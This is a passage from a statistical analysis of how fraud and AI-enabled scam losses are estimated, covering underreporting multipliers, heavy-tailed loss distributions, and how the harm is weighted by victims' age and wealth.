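This left the FTC without a reporting rate for the largest losses, so it calculated two estimates for 2024. The high estimate extends the 6.7% rate to all losses above $1,000. The low estimate assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it.

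| Size of loss | Reported losses | Rate in low estimate | Low estimate | Rate in high estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | 2.0% | $7.7 billion | 2.0% | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | 6.7% | $11.8 billion | 6.7% | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | 100% | $11.8 billion | 6.7% | $176 billion |
| All losses | $12.8 billion | | $31.3 billion | | $195.9 billion |

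(The rows do not add up exactly because the published figures are rounded.)

The whole difference between $31 billion and $196 billion comes from the bottom bracket, which contains 13% of the people who reported a loss and 93% of the money. If r is the share of these large losses that victims report, the estimated total in billions of dollars is

total ≈ 19.5 + 11.8 / r

The total is about $43 billion if victims report half of the money in this bracket, and about $79 billion if they report a fifth of it. A study of how often people report losses of $50,000 or $500,000 would help narrow this range much more than better data on small frauds, which would make little difference.

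Neither extreme seems likely. Many victims of large frauds feel ashamed, so probably not all of them come forward. But somebody who has lost their retirement savings also has a stronger reason to contact the authorities than somebody who has lost $2,000. The FTC presents both estimates and stresses the uncertainty. When it discussed underreporting in testimony to Congress a few months later, it gave only the high estimate, saying that the cost could be "as high as $195.9 billion".

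The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, uses a simpler method in *The Scam Economy* (2026). The July update estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, which is the FBI's figure of $20.9 billion multiplied by 7.1. The multiplier comes from a government survey in which 14% of fraud victims had gone to the police, since 1 divided by 0.14 is about 7.1.

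*Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) reports the survey's results for the Bureau of Justice Statistics. The survey was not designed for this purpose, and the 14% of victims who told the police are not the same people as those who complained to IC3. Only 10% of victims told any federal consumer agency, a category that includes IC3, the FTC, the tax authorities and others. If no more than 10% went to IC3, the multiplier for the number of incidents should be at least 10.

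However, applying a multiplier for incidents to losses can greatly exaggerate them. Suppose 90 people lose $100 each and 10 people lose $10,000 each, for a total of $109,000. Nine people in the first group and five in the second report their losses. The reporting rate is 14%, as in the survey, but the reported losses are $50,900, or 47% of the total. Multiplying them by 7.1 gives about $361,000, more than three times the true total.

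Something like this probably happens in practice, since Morgan found that victims who went to the police had lost more on average than those who did not. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges in its original March edition that people may be more likely to report large losses, but it still uses the 14% rate for money and describes its estimate as a floor. The low rate of complaints to IC3 makes that estimate too low, but more frequent reporting of large losses would make it too high. The FTC's low estimate shows that the true total could be far smaller.

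The survey also provides very little data on the types of fraud that cause the largest losses reported to the FBI. It covered 51,200 adults, of whom only about eight would have been victims of investment fraud, based on Morgan's national estimate. That was too few to publish a reporting rate for this type of fraud, which makes up 41% of the losses that the Consumer Federation scales up. The survey excluded frauds against businesses, yet the Consumer Federation also applies the multiplier to business email compromise. The average loss in the survey was $1,090, about a twentieth of the average loss per FBI complaint.

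Other reporting rates would give very different totals. The Consumer Federation of America lists several, ranging from 2.6% of victims who told a government agency to 43% who told some "relevant authority", which probably includes banks. Dividing the FBI's loss figure by these rates gives about $803 billion and $49 billion. The rates differ partly because the surveys covered different authorities. Scaling up the FBI's figure requires the share of stolen money that victims report to IC3, which none of these surveys measured.

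Another, smaller error is describing the $148 billion as American losses. The FBI's total includes almost $1.6 billion reported by complainants in other countries, which becomes roughly $11 billion after multiplication.

Applying the same multiplier to AI makes the problems worse. The Consumer Federation of America uses it to turn the $893 million in AI-related losses into $6.3 billion. The multiplier allows for victims who did not report a fraud, but not for those who reported one without realising that AI was involved, or who mentioned AI when nobody had used it. The federation's press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) also says AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". But the $148.2 billion already includes these losses, because the AI label applies to complaints counted in the FBI's total.

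A fixed multiplier cannot improve an estimate of growth either. The Consumer Federation's estimate rose by 25.8% from 2024 to 2025 because losses reported to the FBI rose by that much, and a greater willingness to report could explain part of both increases. The FTC cites research by two economists who found that making its reporting website easier to use substantially increased the number of reports.

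### When underreporting changes the ranking

Suppose two frauds have reported losses of L₁ and L₂, and victims report fractions r₁ and r₂ of the money they lose. The estimated true losses are then L₁/r₁ and L₂/r₂. If r₁ and r₂ are equal, the fraud with larger reported losses also has larger true losses, and each fraud's share of the total stays the same. The Consumer Federation's multiplier therefore makes every loss figure about seven times larger without giving anyone a reason to change their priorities.

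If the shares differ, the order can change. When L₁ is larger than L₂, it reverses if

r₁ / r₂ > L₁ / L₂

The made-up year had $1 million in losses of $100 each from fake shops, and $5 million in losses of $100,000 each from cloned-voice thefts. Suppose these were only the reported losses. The table scales them up in three ways, using the FTC's reporting rates for the last two.

| | Reported losses | One multiplier of 7.1 | FTC's high assumptions | FTC's low assumptions |
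|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake shops | $1 million | $7.1 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Cloned-voice thefts | $5 million | $35.5 million | $75 million | $5 million |

The cloned-voice thefts rank above the fake shops in the first three columns, but the shops cost ten times as much under the FTC's low assumptions. The last two columns differ only in the share of large thefts that victims are assumed to report.

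A reversal like this is unlikely for phishing and investment fraud in the FBI's data. Reported losses from investment fraud are 40 times larger, so its victims would have to report a share of their losses more than 40 times as large as the share phishing victims report. The FTC's low assumptions allow a ratio of 50, since they assume that 100% of the largest losses and 2% of the smallest are reported, but the ratio would be that high only if nearly all phishing losses were under $1,000 and nearly all investment losses were over $10,000. The average phishing complaint involves $1,127, and many complainants presumably lost nothing, so a good part of the phishing total probably comes from losses over $1,000.

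The ranking of investment fraud above business email compromise is less certain, because its reported losses are only 2.8 times larger. If investment fraud victims reported 30% of their losses and businesses reported 10%, the true totals would be about $29 billion for investment fraud and $30 billion for business email compromise, which would reverse the order. Businesses have a motive not to report, because admitting they were defrauded can damage their reputation. Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of the reporting rate for either crime.

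Reporting rates vary by type of fraud. In the survey Morgan describes, 37% of victims went to the police after a fraud by a fake romantic partner, friend or relative, compared with 10% after a fraud involving products or services. Applying the 14% average to both would overstate the number of relationship frauds relative to product frauds. An analyst could use separate multipliers for the two types, although the rates would still be shares of victims rather than of money lost.

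### Costs that the totals leave out

Even if every victim filed a complaint, the reported losses would be incomplete. In 2025, the FBI received 3,611 complaints about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's computers until somebody pays. The reported losses were only $32.3 million, which puts ransomware 18th of the 26 crime types, slightly above harassment and stalking.

That ranking is misleading because the losses normally exclude lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, as well as payments to outside firms for repairs. Suppose criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand $1 million. The hospital refuses to pay, restores its systems from backups, and loses $5 million in cancelled appointments and repair work. The FBI would normally record a loss of zero. Some organisations do not report a loss, and others report directly to an FBI field office, so their cases are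 missing from the IC3 figures.

A small amount of unrecorded cost would change the ranking. The tenth-costliest named crime on the FBI's list is credit card and check fraud, at about $283 million. Ransomware would pass it if the average complaint involved another $70,000 in disruption and repairs, which is a modest sum for a company that cannot operate for several days. But adding such costs to ransomware alone would be unfair, because other crimes also cause disruption.

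AI-related crimes have the same problem. The FBI lists 16 ransomware complaints that mention AI, with total losses of $0, so a loss-weighted measure gives them no weight. Losses from AI-related employment scams come to almost $13 million. In some of these scams, criminals use fake voices in job interviews, and the FBI believes their main aim is usually to get into company networks. If such a criminal later steals customer data, the cost may appear under another crime type or not at all.

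The Consumer Federation of America lists costs that its own estimate leaves out, including legal fees, lost productivity and mental health treatment. It cites a finding by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells fraud-prevention services, that each dollar financial institutions lose directly to fraud leads to more than five dollars of indirect costs. This ratio can't be assumed to hold for other victims, because it comes from banks and similar companies, which have to investigate cases and deal with regulators. The costs are different for a retired person who loses $50,000, and different again for a hospital with no working computers.

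Recovered money, by contrast, reduces net losses. In 2025 the FBI and its partners froze $679 million out of $1.16 billion in attempted thefts across 3,900 incidents. Subtracting this money would have little effect on the ranking. Even if all of it had belonged to victims of business email compromise and had been returned to them, their losses would have fallen to about $2.4 billion, still more than the $2.1 billion lost to tech support scams, the third-costliest type.

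## Estimating average loss when a few cases dominate

In an estimate of expected loss, the average loss per attack is usually harder to determine than the number of attacks. In the made-up year, every cloned-voice theft cost $100,000. Real thefts vary much more, and adding a single theft of $20 million would raise the average loss across all attacks from $597 to $2,587. If two analysts studied neighbouring years, one with such a theft and one without, their averages could differ by a factor of about four even if criminals had behaved the same way in both years.

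Losses like these have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few very large values make up much of the total. An average becomes less reliable as the tail gets heavier.

### The Pareto distribution

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible loss, the chance that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index. At α = 2, losses above $1 million are a hundred times rarer than losses above $100,000. At α = 1 they are only ten times rarer, so a lower α means a heavier tail.

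The mean of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under the curve of P(X > x). Between 0 and m that area is m, because every loss is at least m. Above m it is m/(α − 1), provided α is greater than 1. Adding the two gives

E[X] = αm/(α − 1)

If α is 1 or less, the area is infinite, so the distribution has no finite mean. At α = 1, losses between $10,000 and $100,000 are a tenth as common as losses between $1,000 and $10,000, but ten times larger. Each tenfold band therefore adds the same amount to the mean, and because the bands continue without limit, their sum is infinite.

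The share of the total that comes from the largest losses also depends only on α. A fraction q of losses exceeds the amount m × q^(−1/α). Losses above any threshold again follow a Pareto distribution with the same α, so their mean is α/(α − 1) times the threshold. Multiplying that mean by q and dividing by the overall mean gives

share of losses held by the largest fraction q = q^(1 − 1/α)

At α = 2, the largest 1% of losses make up 10% of the total. At α = 1.33 they make up 32%.

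| Tail index α | Median loss, if m = $1,000 | Average loss | Share held by the largest 1% | Data needed to halve the typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,260 | $1,500 | 5% | 4 times as much |
| 2 | $1,414 | $2,000 | 10% | Just over 4 times |
| 1.33 | $1,684 | $4,030 | 32% | 16 times |
| 1.1 | $1,878 | $11,000 | 66% | About 2,000 times |
| 0.7 | $2,692 | No finite mean | Not defined | No amount is enough |

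Between α = 3 and α = 1.1 the median rises by half, while the average rises more than sevenfold.

### Why sample averages settle slowly

The last column of the table follows from the size of the largest loss. In a sample of n losses, the largest is typically around m × n^(1/α), the amount that one loss in n exceeds. With m = $1,000 and α = 1.33, the largest of 100 losses is about $32,000, which adds $320 to the sample average. The largest of 10,000 losses is about $1 million, which adds about $100, so a hundred times as much data reduces the largest loss's contribution to the average only about threefold.

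When the tail exponent α is between 1 and 2, the typical error in the average shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/α)), where n is the number of cases. Halving the error takes 2^(α/(α − 1)) times as much data, which is about 16 times as much at α = 1.33. When α is above 2, the variance is finite and halving the error takes four times as much data.

The sample average is also usually too low. At α = 1.33, about three-quarters of large samples have an average below the true mean, because most samples contain too few of the rare, very large losses. The remaining quarter contain too many, and their averages can be far above the true mean. Someone with a short record of a new type of attack will therefore probably underestimate its average loss.

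Nobody can steal more money than exists, so losses have a ceiling and their average must be finite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that the financial world is finite but argue that models without a finite mean often fit the data better. Adding a ceiling to such a model makes its average finite, but the average then depends on the ceiling chosen, as the next table shows for a smallest loss of $1,000.

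| Largest possible loss | Average at α = 1.33 | Average at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $3,720 | $24,000 |
| $100 million | $3,960 | $103,000 |
| $10 billion | $4,020 | $417,000 |

The ceiling on losses hardly affects the average when α = 1.33, but when α = 0.7, raising the ceiling a hundredfold roughly quadruples the average. A few years of data will rarely show where the ceiling is.

### Tail indices for breaches, bank losses and thefts

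Nobody seems to have a good estimate of α for AI misuse, but researchers have studied related kinds of loss. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2018) analyses data breaches, and *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) analyses the cost of cyber incidents. Chen and Wang report the tail index from that work, along with Moscadelli's 2004 results for banks' operational losses, which include fraud and system failures. More recently, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) covers cyber-insurance claims, and *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) covers attacks on cryptocurrency systems.

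| Study | Data | Size measured in | Published exponent | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | 956 breaches, 2000–2008 | Identity records | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Eling and Wirfs | Cyber losses from an operational-risk database | Money | 0.6–0.7 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Moscadelli | Losses in eight lines of banking | Money | 0.7–1.2 | 0.7–1.2 |
| Henderson and colleagues | Over 150 cyber events, 2020–2024 | Companies affected | 1.74 | 0.74 |
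| Elem and Talmon | 601 cryptocurrency exploits, 2016–2026 | Money | 1.33 | Unclear |

The last two columns can differ because α has two meanings in this literature. Some authors use it for the tail index, which describes the chance of a loss above x. Others use it for the exponent of the probability density, which describes the chance of a loss of about size x. The density exponent is always larger by 1. Henderson and colleagues use the density exponent, 1.74, and calculate that events ten times larger are about 5.5 times rarer, which matches a tail index of 0.74. Someone who mistook 1.74 for the tail index would calculate an average of 2.4 times the smallest event, when the fitted distribution has no finite average.

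Elem and Talmon do not say whether their figure of 1.33 is the density exponent or the tail index, and neither fits their data well. If it were the density exponent, the tail index would be 0.33, and the largest exploit would typically account for about two-thirds of all losses. But the theft from the Ronin network, one of the largest they describe, took $625 million out of a total of $9.6 billion, or under 7%. If 1.33 were the tail index, the largest 50 exploits should account for 54% of losses. Fewer than 50 account for about 80%, which would suggest a tail index of 1.1 or less.

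The statistical test also has a problem. Elem and Talmon report p < 0.001 as confirmation of a power law, the family of distributions to which the Pareto belongs. In a test of fit, a low p-value normally counts against the model, because data drawn from the fitted distribution would rarely match it so badly. Henderson and colleagues, for example, treat a power law as plausible when p is above 0.1, and their own data give 0.52. So 1.33 is useful for worked examples, but not for estimating what the average exploit costs. The concentration of losses in a few dozen cases does not depend on the fit and is much better evidence of a heavy tail.

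Counts of records or companies also don't measure financial loss directly. If the number of records breached has tail index α, and the cost of a breach is proportional to that number raised to a power k, then the tail index for cost is α/k. For example, if a breach ten times larger costs only about three times as much, k is about 0.5. A tail index of 0.7 for records then becomes 1.4 for cost, so the mean cost is finite. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record does fall as breaches get larger. Their data also include the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which was caused by a faulty software update rather than an attack.

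Eling and Wirfs avoid this problem by using costs, but their source has gaps. An earlier paper from the project, *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk* (Eling and Wirfs, 2015), found 994 cyber incidents among 22,075 operational losses in a commercial database. *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses of German…* criticises public databases of this type as especially incomplete for smaller companies and smaller events. Missing only the smallest losses has little effect on an estimate of the tail, but the estimate is biased if the share of missing losses changes with size across the whole range. If a loss's chance of entering the database doubles with each tenfold increase in size, a true α of 1.0 will be estimated as 0.7.

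Even with perfect coverage, these estimates would be imprecise. The usual method takes the k losses above some threshold, divides each by the threshold, averages the natural logarithms of the results, and takes the reciprocal of that average to get the tail index, α. For losses of $150,000, $200,000, $400,000, $1 million and $3 million and a threshold of $100,000, the average logarithm is 1.64 and α is 0.61. If the largest loss were $30 million instead, α would fall to 0.48, while the average loss would rise from $950,000 to $6.35 million. A single case therefore affects the tail index much less than it affects the average.

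The estimate's standard error is still about α/√k, and k, the number of losses used, is small because only large losses belong in the calculation. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the largest 1–5%. For 994 incidents that is at most 50, so an estimate of 0.7 would have a 95% range of about 0.5 to 0.9. For 601 exploits it is at most 30, and an estimate of 1.33 would have a range of about 0.9 to 1.8, which is too wide to establish whether the mean is finite. Moscadelli's estimates for banks were similarly imprecise. Six of the eight were below 1, but only two significantly so.

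Maillart and Sornette's data give one reason to favour counting. The number of breaches rose explosively until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the proportions of large and small breaches stayed about the same. A plain count would have captured this change in the threat, while a total of stolen records would have exaggerated it, because at α = 0.7 doubling the number of breaches multiplies the typical total by about 2.7. The average breach would have seemed to grow by about a third, only because more breaches meant more chances for a rare huge one.

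### The lognormal alternative

The main alternative to a power law for cyber losses is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme*, a report by the cybersecurity research firm Cyentia, finds that ten years of losses from the data vendor Advisen "neatly fit" a lognormal, with a typical loss of about $200,000. Yet *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2024), which also uses Advisen's data, describes cyber losses as typically lacking a finite mean, which a lognormal always has.

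The disagreement is partly about which losses to fit. A lognormal can describe the whole range well even if it is wrong about the top few percent, while a Pareto fit usually ignores everything below a high threshold. But the two distributions can be hard to tell apart even among large losses. Halperin (*Keep It Real*, 2017) found that they fit about equally well for most categories of large losses at big financial institutions. Henderson and colleagues found that a lognormal fit their events slightly better than a power law, but the difference was not statistically significant.

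A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean, equal to the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the loss, but a few large losses can still dominate the average. With a median of $200,000 and a σ of 2, the mean is about $1.5 million, and the largest 1% of losses make up 37% of the total, more than under a Pareto distribution with α = 1.33. If σ is 2.5, the mean is $4.6 million. Estimating the mean with a standard error of 10% would take about 5,400 incidents when σ is 2 and about 52,000 when it is 2.5.

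The choice between the lognormal and Pareto models matters most for losses larger than any on record. Under a lognormal with a median of $200,000 and σ = 2, about 1 in 5,200 of the losses above $20 million would exceed $2 billion. Under a Pareto tail with α = 0.7, about 1 in 25 would. An analyst can ignore this difference when describing last year's losses, but should estimate expected loss under both models, since the data often won't rule out either.

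### Whether consumer fraud has the same tail

Most of these estimates come from data on organisations, and a single attack on an organisation can expose millions of records or hundreds of millions of dollars. But individual fraud victims can lose only what they own and can borrow. Their average loss must therefore be finite, because it can't exceed their average wealth plus their average credit. That limit is still loose, because a few victims are very rich.

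The FTC publishes enough detail about people aged 60 and over to check where the limit starts to matter. These figures leave out complaints to the FBI.

| Size of reported loss | Reports in 2020 | Reports in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 60,930 | 84,776 | +39% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 6,965 | 19,679 | +183% |
| Over $100,000 | 1,136 | 5,125 | +351% |

In 2024, 21% of those who lost more than $10,000 lost more than $100,000. A Pareto distribution with α = 0.68 gives the same percentage, so the tail in this range is as heavy as the tail for data breaches.

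But the pattern cannot continue much further. If each tenfold increase in size kept 21% of the reports, about 1,060 people would have lost over $1 million, and about 220 of them over $10 million. Those 1,060 people would have lost at least $3 billion in total. According to the FTC, all losses over $100,000 made up 68% of a total of nearly $2.4 billion, or about $1.6 billion. That is an average of about $318,000 per report. A Pareto distribution starting at $100,000 has that average when α is about 1.5. The tail evidently gets thinner somewhere above $100,000, as we would expect if victims start to run out of money.

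For this kind of fraud, an average exists and a large agency can estimate it reasonably well, but it describes the typical case poorly. The average reported loss for people over 60 in 2024 was about $22,000. The median for people aged 80 and over, the group whose losses differed most from those of younger adults, was just over $1,600.

The distribution of older people's reported losses also changed over time, unlike that of Maillart and Sornette's breaches. From 2020 to 2024, the number of older people reporting a loss rose by 59%, but the amount they lost rose fourfold. The FTC attributes the increase largely to losses over $100,000, and its figures support this. Those losses grew more than fivefold, so they must account for at least $1.3 billion of the $1.8 billion rise. The FTC gives the same explanation for the growth in reported losses among consumers of all ages since 2020, although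 a greater willingness to report could explain some of that growth.

The FBI also counts large losses for two groups. In 2025, 12,444 of the 201,266 complainants aged 60 and over (6%) lost more than $100,000, as did 18,589 of the 181,565 people whose complaints involved cryptocurrency (10%). If these large losses averaged $318,000, as in the FTC's data, they would make up about half of the money lost in each group.

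Attacks on businesses probably fall between consumer fraud and data breaches. A company's assets also limit its losses, but Chen and Wang cite evidence that company sizes follow a power law with α close to 1. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest breaches grew faster than the size of the organisations that suffered them. An average based on thefts from small companies could therefore be far too low for a year in which criminals steal from a very large one.

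### Summaries that one case cannot dominate

Analysts have several ways to keep a single huge loss from dominating their results. The table applies some of them to the made-up year, with and without the extra $20 million theft.

| Summary | Without the $20 million theft | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $597 | $2,587 |
| Median loss | $100 | $100 |
| Number of losses above $50,000 | 50 | 51 |
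| Average with each loss capped at $100,000 | $597 | $607 |
| Average without the largest case | $587 | $597 |

The median is the steadiest measure, and it reasonably describes what a victim usually loses. But it doesn't reflect the large thefts at all, and would stay at $100 even if all 50 cloned-voice thefts cost $10 million each. Multiplying it by the number of attacks also wouldn't give the total loss. In the made-up year, the result would be about $1 million instead of $6 million.

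Counting losses above a fixed threshold works better for tracking serious cases. If the 5,125 reports of losses over $100,000 were independent, their number would vary randomly by only about 1.4%, however large the individual losses were. But the count treats a theft of $101,000 the same as one of $50 million. It also rises with inflation. If every loss grew by 20% along with prices, about 14% more cases would exceed the threshold, assuming a tail index of 0.7. That is far too little to explain a rise of 351%, but it could easily account for a small annual increase.

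Capping each loss makes the error in the average shrink at the normal rate, so four times the data halves it. It also keeps some information about the size of moderate losses. But it excludes all money above the cap. With a cap of $100,000, the FTC's total for older adults in 2024 would fall by almost half, and the missing money would come from the cases that drove the increase. Anyone publishing a capped average should also say how much money the cap removed.

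To estimate the true average, including cases worse than any on record, an analyst has to model the tail. The standard technique is peaks-over-threshold fitting. The analyst chooses a high threshold u, uses the ordinary average for losses below it, and fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which larger losses exceed it:

P(X − u > y, given that X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

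Here β sets the scale and ξ is 1/α. If ξ is below 1, the average excess is β/(1 − ξ). The overall average is then

E[X] = (share below u × average below u) + (share above u × (u + average excess))

In the FTC's data on older adults, 95.3% of reports fall below a threshold of $100,000 and average about $7,350, while 4.7% exceed it and average about $318,000. Weighting the two groups by their shares gives an overall average of $22,000, which matches the plain average because the α of 1.5 came from that average. Separating the groups lets the analyst see how much the overall average depends on the tail. If α were 1.2, the average above the threshold would be $600,000 and the overall average about $35,000.

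It is easy to overlook how much this method depends on the assumption that the fitted curve continues beyond the largest known loss. Henderson and colleagues extrapolate to an event 100 times larger than the largest in their data and expect one every 206 years on average, but the standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years. The choice of threshold also matters, because a low one lets ordinary losses distort the fit and a high one leaves too few cases. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) proposes a way to detect the threshold automatically, which at least stops analysts from choosing one to get the answer they prefer. Chen and Wang add that a common graphical check of the fit fails in the case where it would be most useful, when the mean is infinite.

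The easiest precaution is to show results with and without the largest case, which readers can understand without knowing statistics. In the FBI's data, people in Oregon filed 2,175 complaints involving cryptocurrency in 2025 and reported losses of $546 million. The average was $251,000, four times the national figure. Removing about $410 million in losses would bring it down to the national average, so one or a few very large thefts may well explain the gap. The largest case is a real theft, not a data error, so an analyst who publishes only the lower figure hides the most harmful event of the year.

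The same precaution matters even more for small categories of AI misuse. The FBI received 63 AI-related complaints about counterfeiting and stolen intellectual property, with losses totaling $10.1 million. These complaints make up under 3% of all complaints of that type but 38% of the losses, and their average loss is 22 times that of the rest. AI may make these crimes far more costly, but a single complaint of about $10 million would produce the same figures.

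For categories this small, an analyst might do better to count the AI-related cases separately but take the average loss from a larger group. Malavasi and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that sorting cyber incidents by type helped to forecast how many would occur, but their forecasts of cost were often indistinguishable from those based on a random classification. Multiplying the 135 complaints about AI-related business email compromise by the average loss for all business email compromise gives $16.6 million, compared with the reported $30.3 million. The lower figure is less sensitive to one unusual theft, but it assumes that AI has no effect on how much criminals steal each time. If cloned voices do persuade companies to send larger payments, the estimate will miss that effect until there are enough cases to calculate a separate average.

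## Accounting for victims and for harm without a price

Adding up losses treats every dollar alike, no matter who lost it, and gives no weight to harm that costs the victim no money. To correct for this, an analyst needs to know how many people an attack reached, how many it hurt, and how badly.

### From people reached to people harmed

In the made-up year, fake shops advertised to 2 million people and took 10,000 payments of $100. Suppose 40,000 people clicked on the advertisements and 8,000 of them paid, including 2,000 who paid twice.

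| Denominator | Number | Loss for each | Share who lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 2,000,000 | $0.50 | 0.4% |
| People who clicked | 40,000 | $25 | 20% |
| Payments | 10,000 | $100 | |
| Victims | 8,000 | $125 | 100% |

All four rows describe the same $1 million. The stages multiply:

total loss = people reached × share who respond × share of those who pay × payments per victim × average payment

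Here that is 2,000,000 × 2% × 20% × 1.25 × $100.

As with self-driving crashes, the rate of harm can fall while the total grows. If AI tools made advertising so cheap that the gang reached 4 million people, and 10,000 of them paid, the risk per person reached would fall from 0.4% to 0.25%, but the number of victims would rise by 25%.

Reports should count repeat victims separately because they are easier to find than first-time victims. If banks persuaded everyone who had paid a fake shop not to pay again, they would prevent 2,000 of the 10,000 payments by contacting 8,000 people instead of 2 million.

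Real data rarely cover every stage. The FTC received 421,031 fraud reports from people aged 60 and over in 2024, of which 109,580 described a loss. The average loss was about $22,000 across the reports with a loss, and about $5,700 across all reports. The share of reports with a loss, 26%, does not measure how often scams succeed, because most people who ignore a scam never report it. Experiments that send simulated phishing emails to volunteers, including older people, can measure the response rate directly.

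The FBI counts complaints rather than people and warns that some complainants file more than once, so readers cannot calculate the number of victims or payments per victim from its annual report.

### Risk and size of loss by age

In 2025, the FBI received 201,266 complaints from people aged 60 and over and 112,069 from people in their twenties. The table compares the two groups, and its last two rows are based on assumed populations of roughly 80 million US residents aged 60 and over and 45 million in their twenties.

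| | In their twenties | 60 and over | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 112,069 | 201,266 | 1.8 |
| Losses | $563 million | $7.7 billion | 13.8 |
| Loss per complaint | $5,025 | $38,500 | 7.7 |
| Complaints per 100,000 residents | About 250 | About 250 | 1.0 |
| Loss per resident | About $12.50 | About $97 | 7.7 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that older people complain almost twice as often, that they complain equally often, or that they lose nearly 14 times as much. Almost all of the difference between the groups is in the size of the loss. If these complaints are a fair guide to who gets targeted, a campaign to stop older people from being targeted at all would address the wrong problem.

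The figures by age are an imperfect guide. Complaints without an age make up about a fifth of both the complaints and the losses. Some losses also belong to an employer rather than the person who reported them. People aged 60 and over reported $568 million in losses from business email compromise, and the FBI includes complaints they filed on behalf of a business.

Trends by age are even harder to interpret. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while phishing complaints as a whole fell. Older people's share therefore rose from under 1% to a quarter in two years. Such a large shift probably means that far more complaints now include an age. Phishing accounts for nearly half of the 37% rise in older people's complaints from 2024 to 2025, so much of that rise may also reflect more complete age data.

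The FTC's figures separate the risk of losing money from the size of the loss more clearly, because they distinguish reports with a loss from those without one. After adjusting for population, the FTC found that older adults were less likely than younger adults to report losing money, but nearly twice as likely to report losing more than $100,000. Older adults also filed many more reports of scams in which they lost no money. The FTC doesn't claim to know whether this is because they are better at spotting scams or just more willing to report them.

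The same split appears within single types of fraud. Older adults were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to a tech support scam, in which a caller pretends to fix the victim's computer. They were much less likely to report losing money to an investment scam, yet those scams cost them more in total than any other type.

Reported losses also vary with who files the report. Relatives, carers or other third parties filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for all reports from that age group. Perhaps relatives only file a report when the loss is large. If so, the data will miss some large losses among people who have nobody to notice them.

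The gap between count and money is even larger for complaints that mention AI. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of these complaints but reported 39% of the losses, or $352 million. Those aged 17 or younger filed 355 complaints and reported losses of $126,391, about $356 each. A loss-weighted measure of AI misuse would give all of those children together about the same weight as one average complainant aged 60 or over, who lost $112,000.

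### When equal losses do unequal harm

A person with $10,000 who loses $5,000 will probably suffer more than a person with $1 million who loses $100,000, even though the second loss is 20 times larger. Economists often model this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount. For someone with wealth w who loses L,

harm = ln(w) − ln(w − L) = −ln(1 − L/w)

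Only the share of wealth lost matters. The $5,000 loss takes half of the victim's wealth and scores 0.693, while the $100,000 loss takes a tenth and scores 0.105, so the $5,000 loss weighs about 6.6 times as much.

The logarithm is the case η = 1 in a family of assumptions where the value of an extra dollar is proportional to w^(−η). A higher η gives more weight to losses by poorer people.

| η | Harm of the $5,000 loss divided by harm of the $100,000 loss |
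|---|---|
| 0 (plain dollars) | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6.6 |
| 2 | 900 |

The ranking reverses when η is just above 0.6. Adding up plain dollars also involves a choice about η, because it assumes that a dollar matters as much to a millionaire as to somebody who needs it for rent.

The case for weighting is clearest in the worst frauds. The FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) reports that some people aged 60 and over emptied their bank accounts and even retirement savings after criminals sent them fake security alerts. A dollar total counts such a loss the same as an equal loss to a richer victim who barely had to change their plans.

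Weighting could also change the comparison between age groups. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, cites FTC median losses for 2024 of about $417 for victims in their twenties and $1,000 for those in their seventies, and attributes the gap partly to older people having more to lose. If people in their seventies typically have more than 2.4 times the wealth of people in their twenties, which seems very likely, the typical older victim loses a smaller share of their wealth.

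But the answer depends on what counts as wealth. Suppose a 25-year-old with $10,000 in savings loses $5,000, and a retired person with $300,000 loses $100,000. If wealth means only savings, the young person's loss weighs 1.7 times as much as the retired person's. If it also includes $1 million in future earnings for the young person and $200,000 in future pension payments for the retired person, the retired person's loss weighs 45 times as much as the young person's, because the young person can earn the money back.

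The formula also fails for the poorest victims. It assigns infinite harm to losing everything, so a single person who lost their last $50 would outweigh every other victim in the country. It is undefined for someone whose debts exceed their savings. Including future income or setting a minimum level of wealth avoids both problems, but then the results depend heavily on the minimum chosen.

Some people would also object on principle to a measure that made robbing the rich count for less, because they think the police should protect everyone's property equally. Plain dollars are the right unit for some questions, such as how much money criminals have to spend on their next campaign. The formula also doesn't fit businesses, since a company's loss falls on some mixture of owners, staff and customers.

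The practical objection is the hardest to overcome, because fraud statistics seldom record how much money victims had. An agency could instead ask each victim whether they lost less than a tenth of their savings, more than half, or something in between. Counting the people who lost more than half would show where fraud was ruining people, and nobody would have to choose η.

### Sextortion

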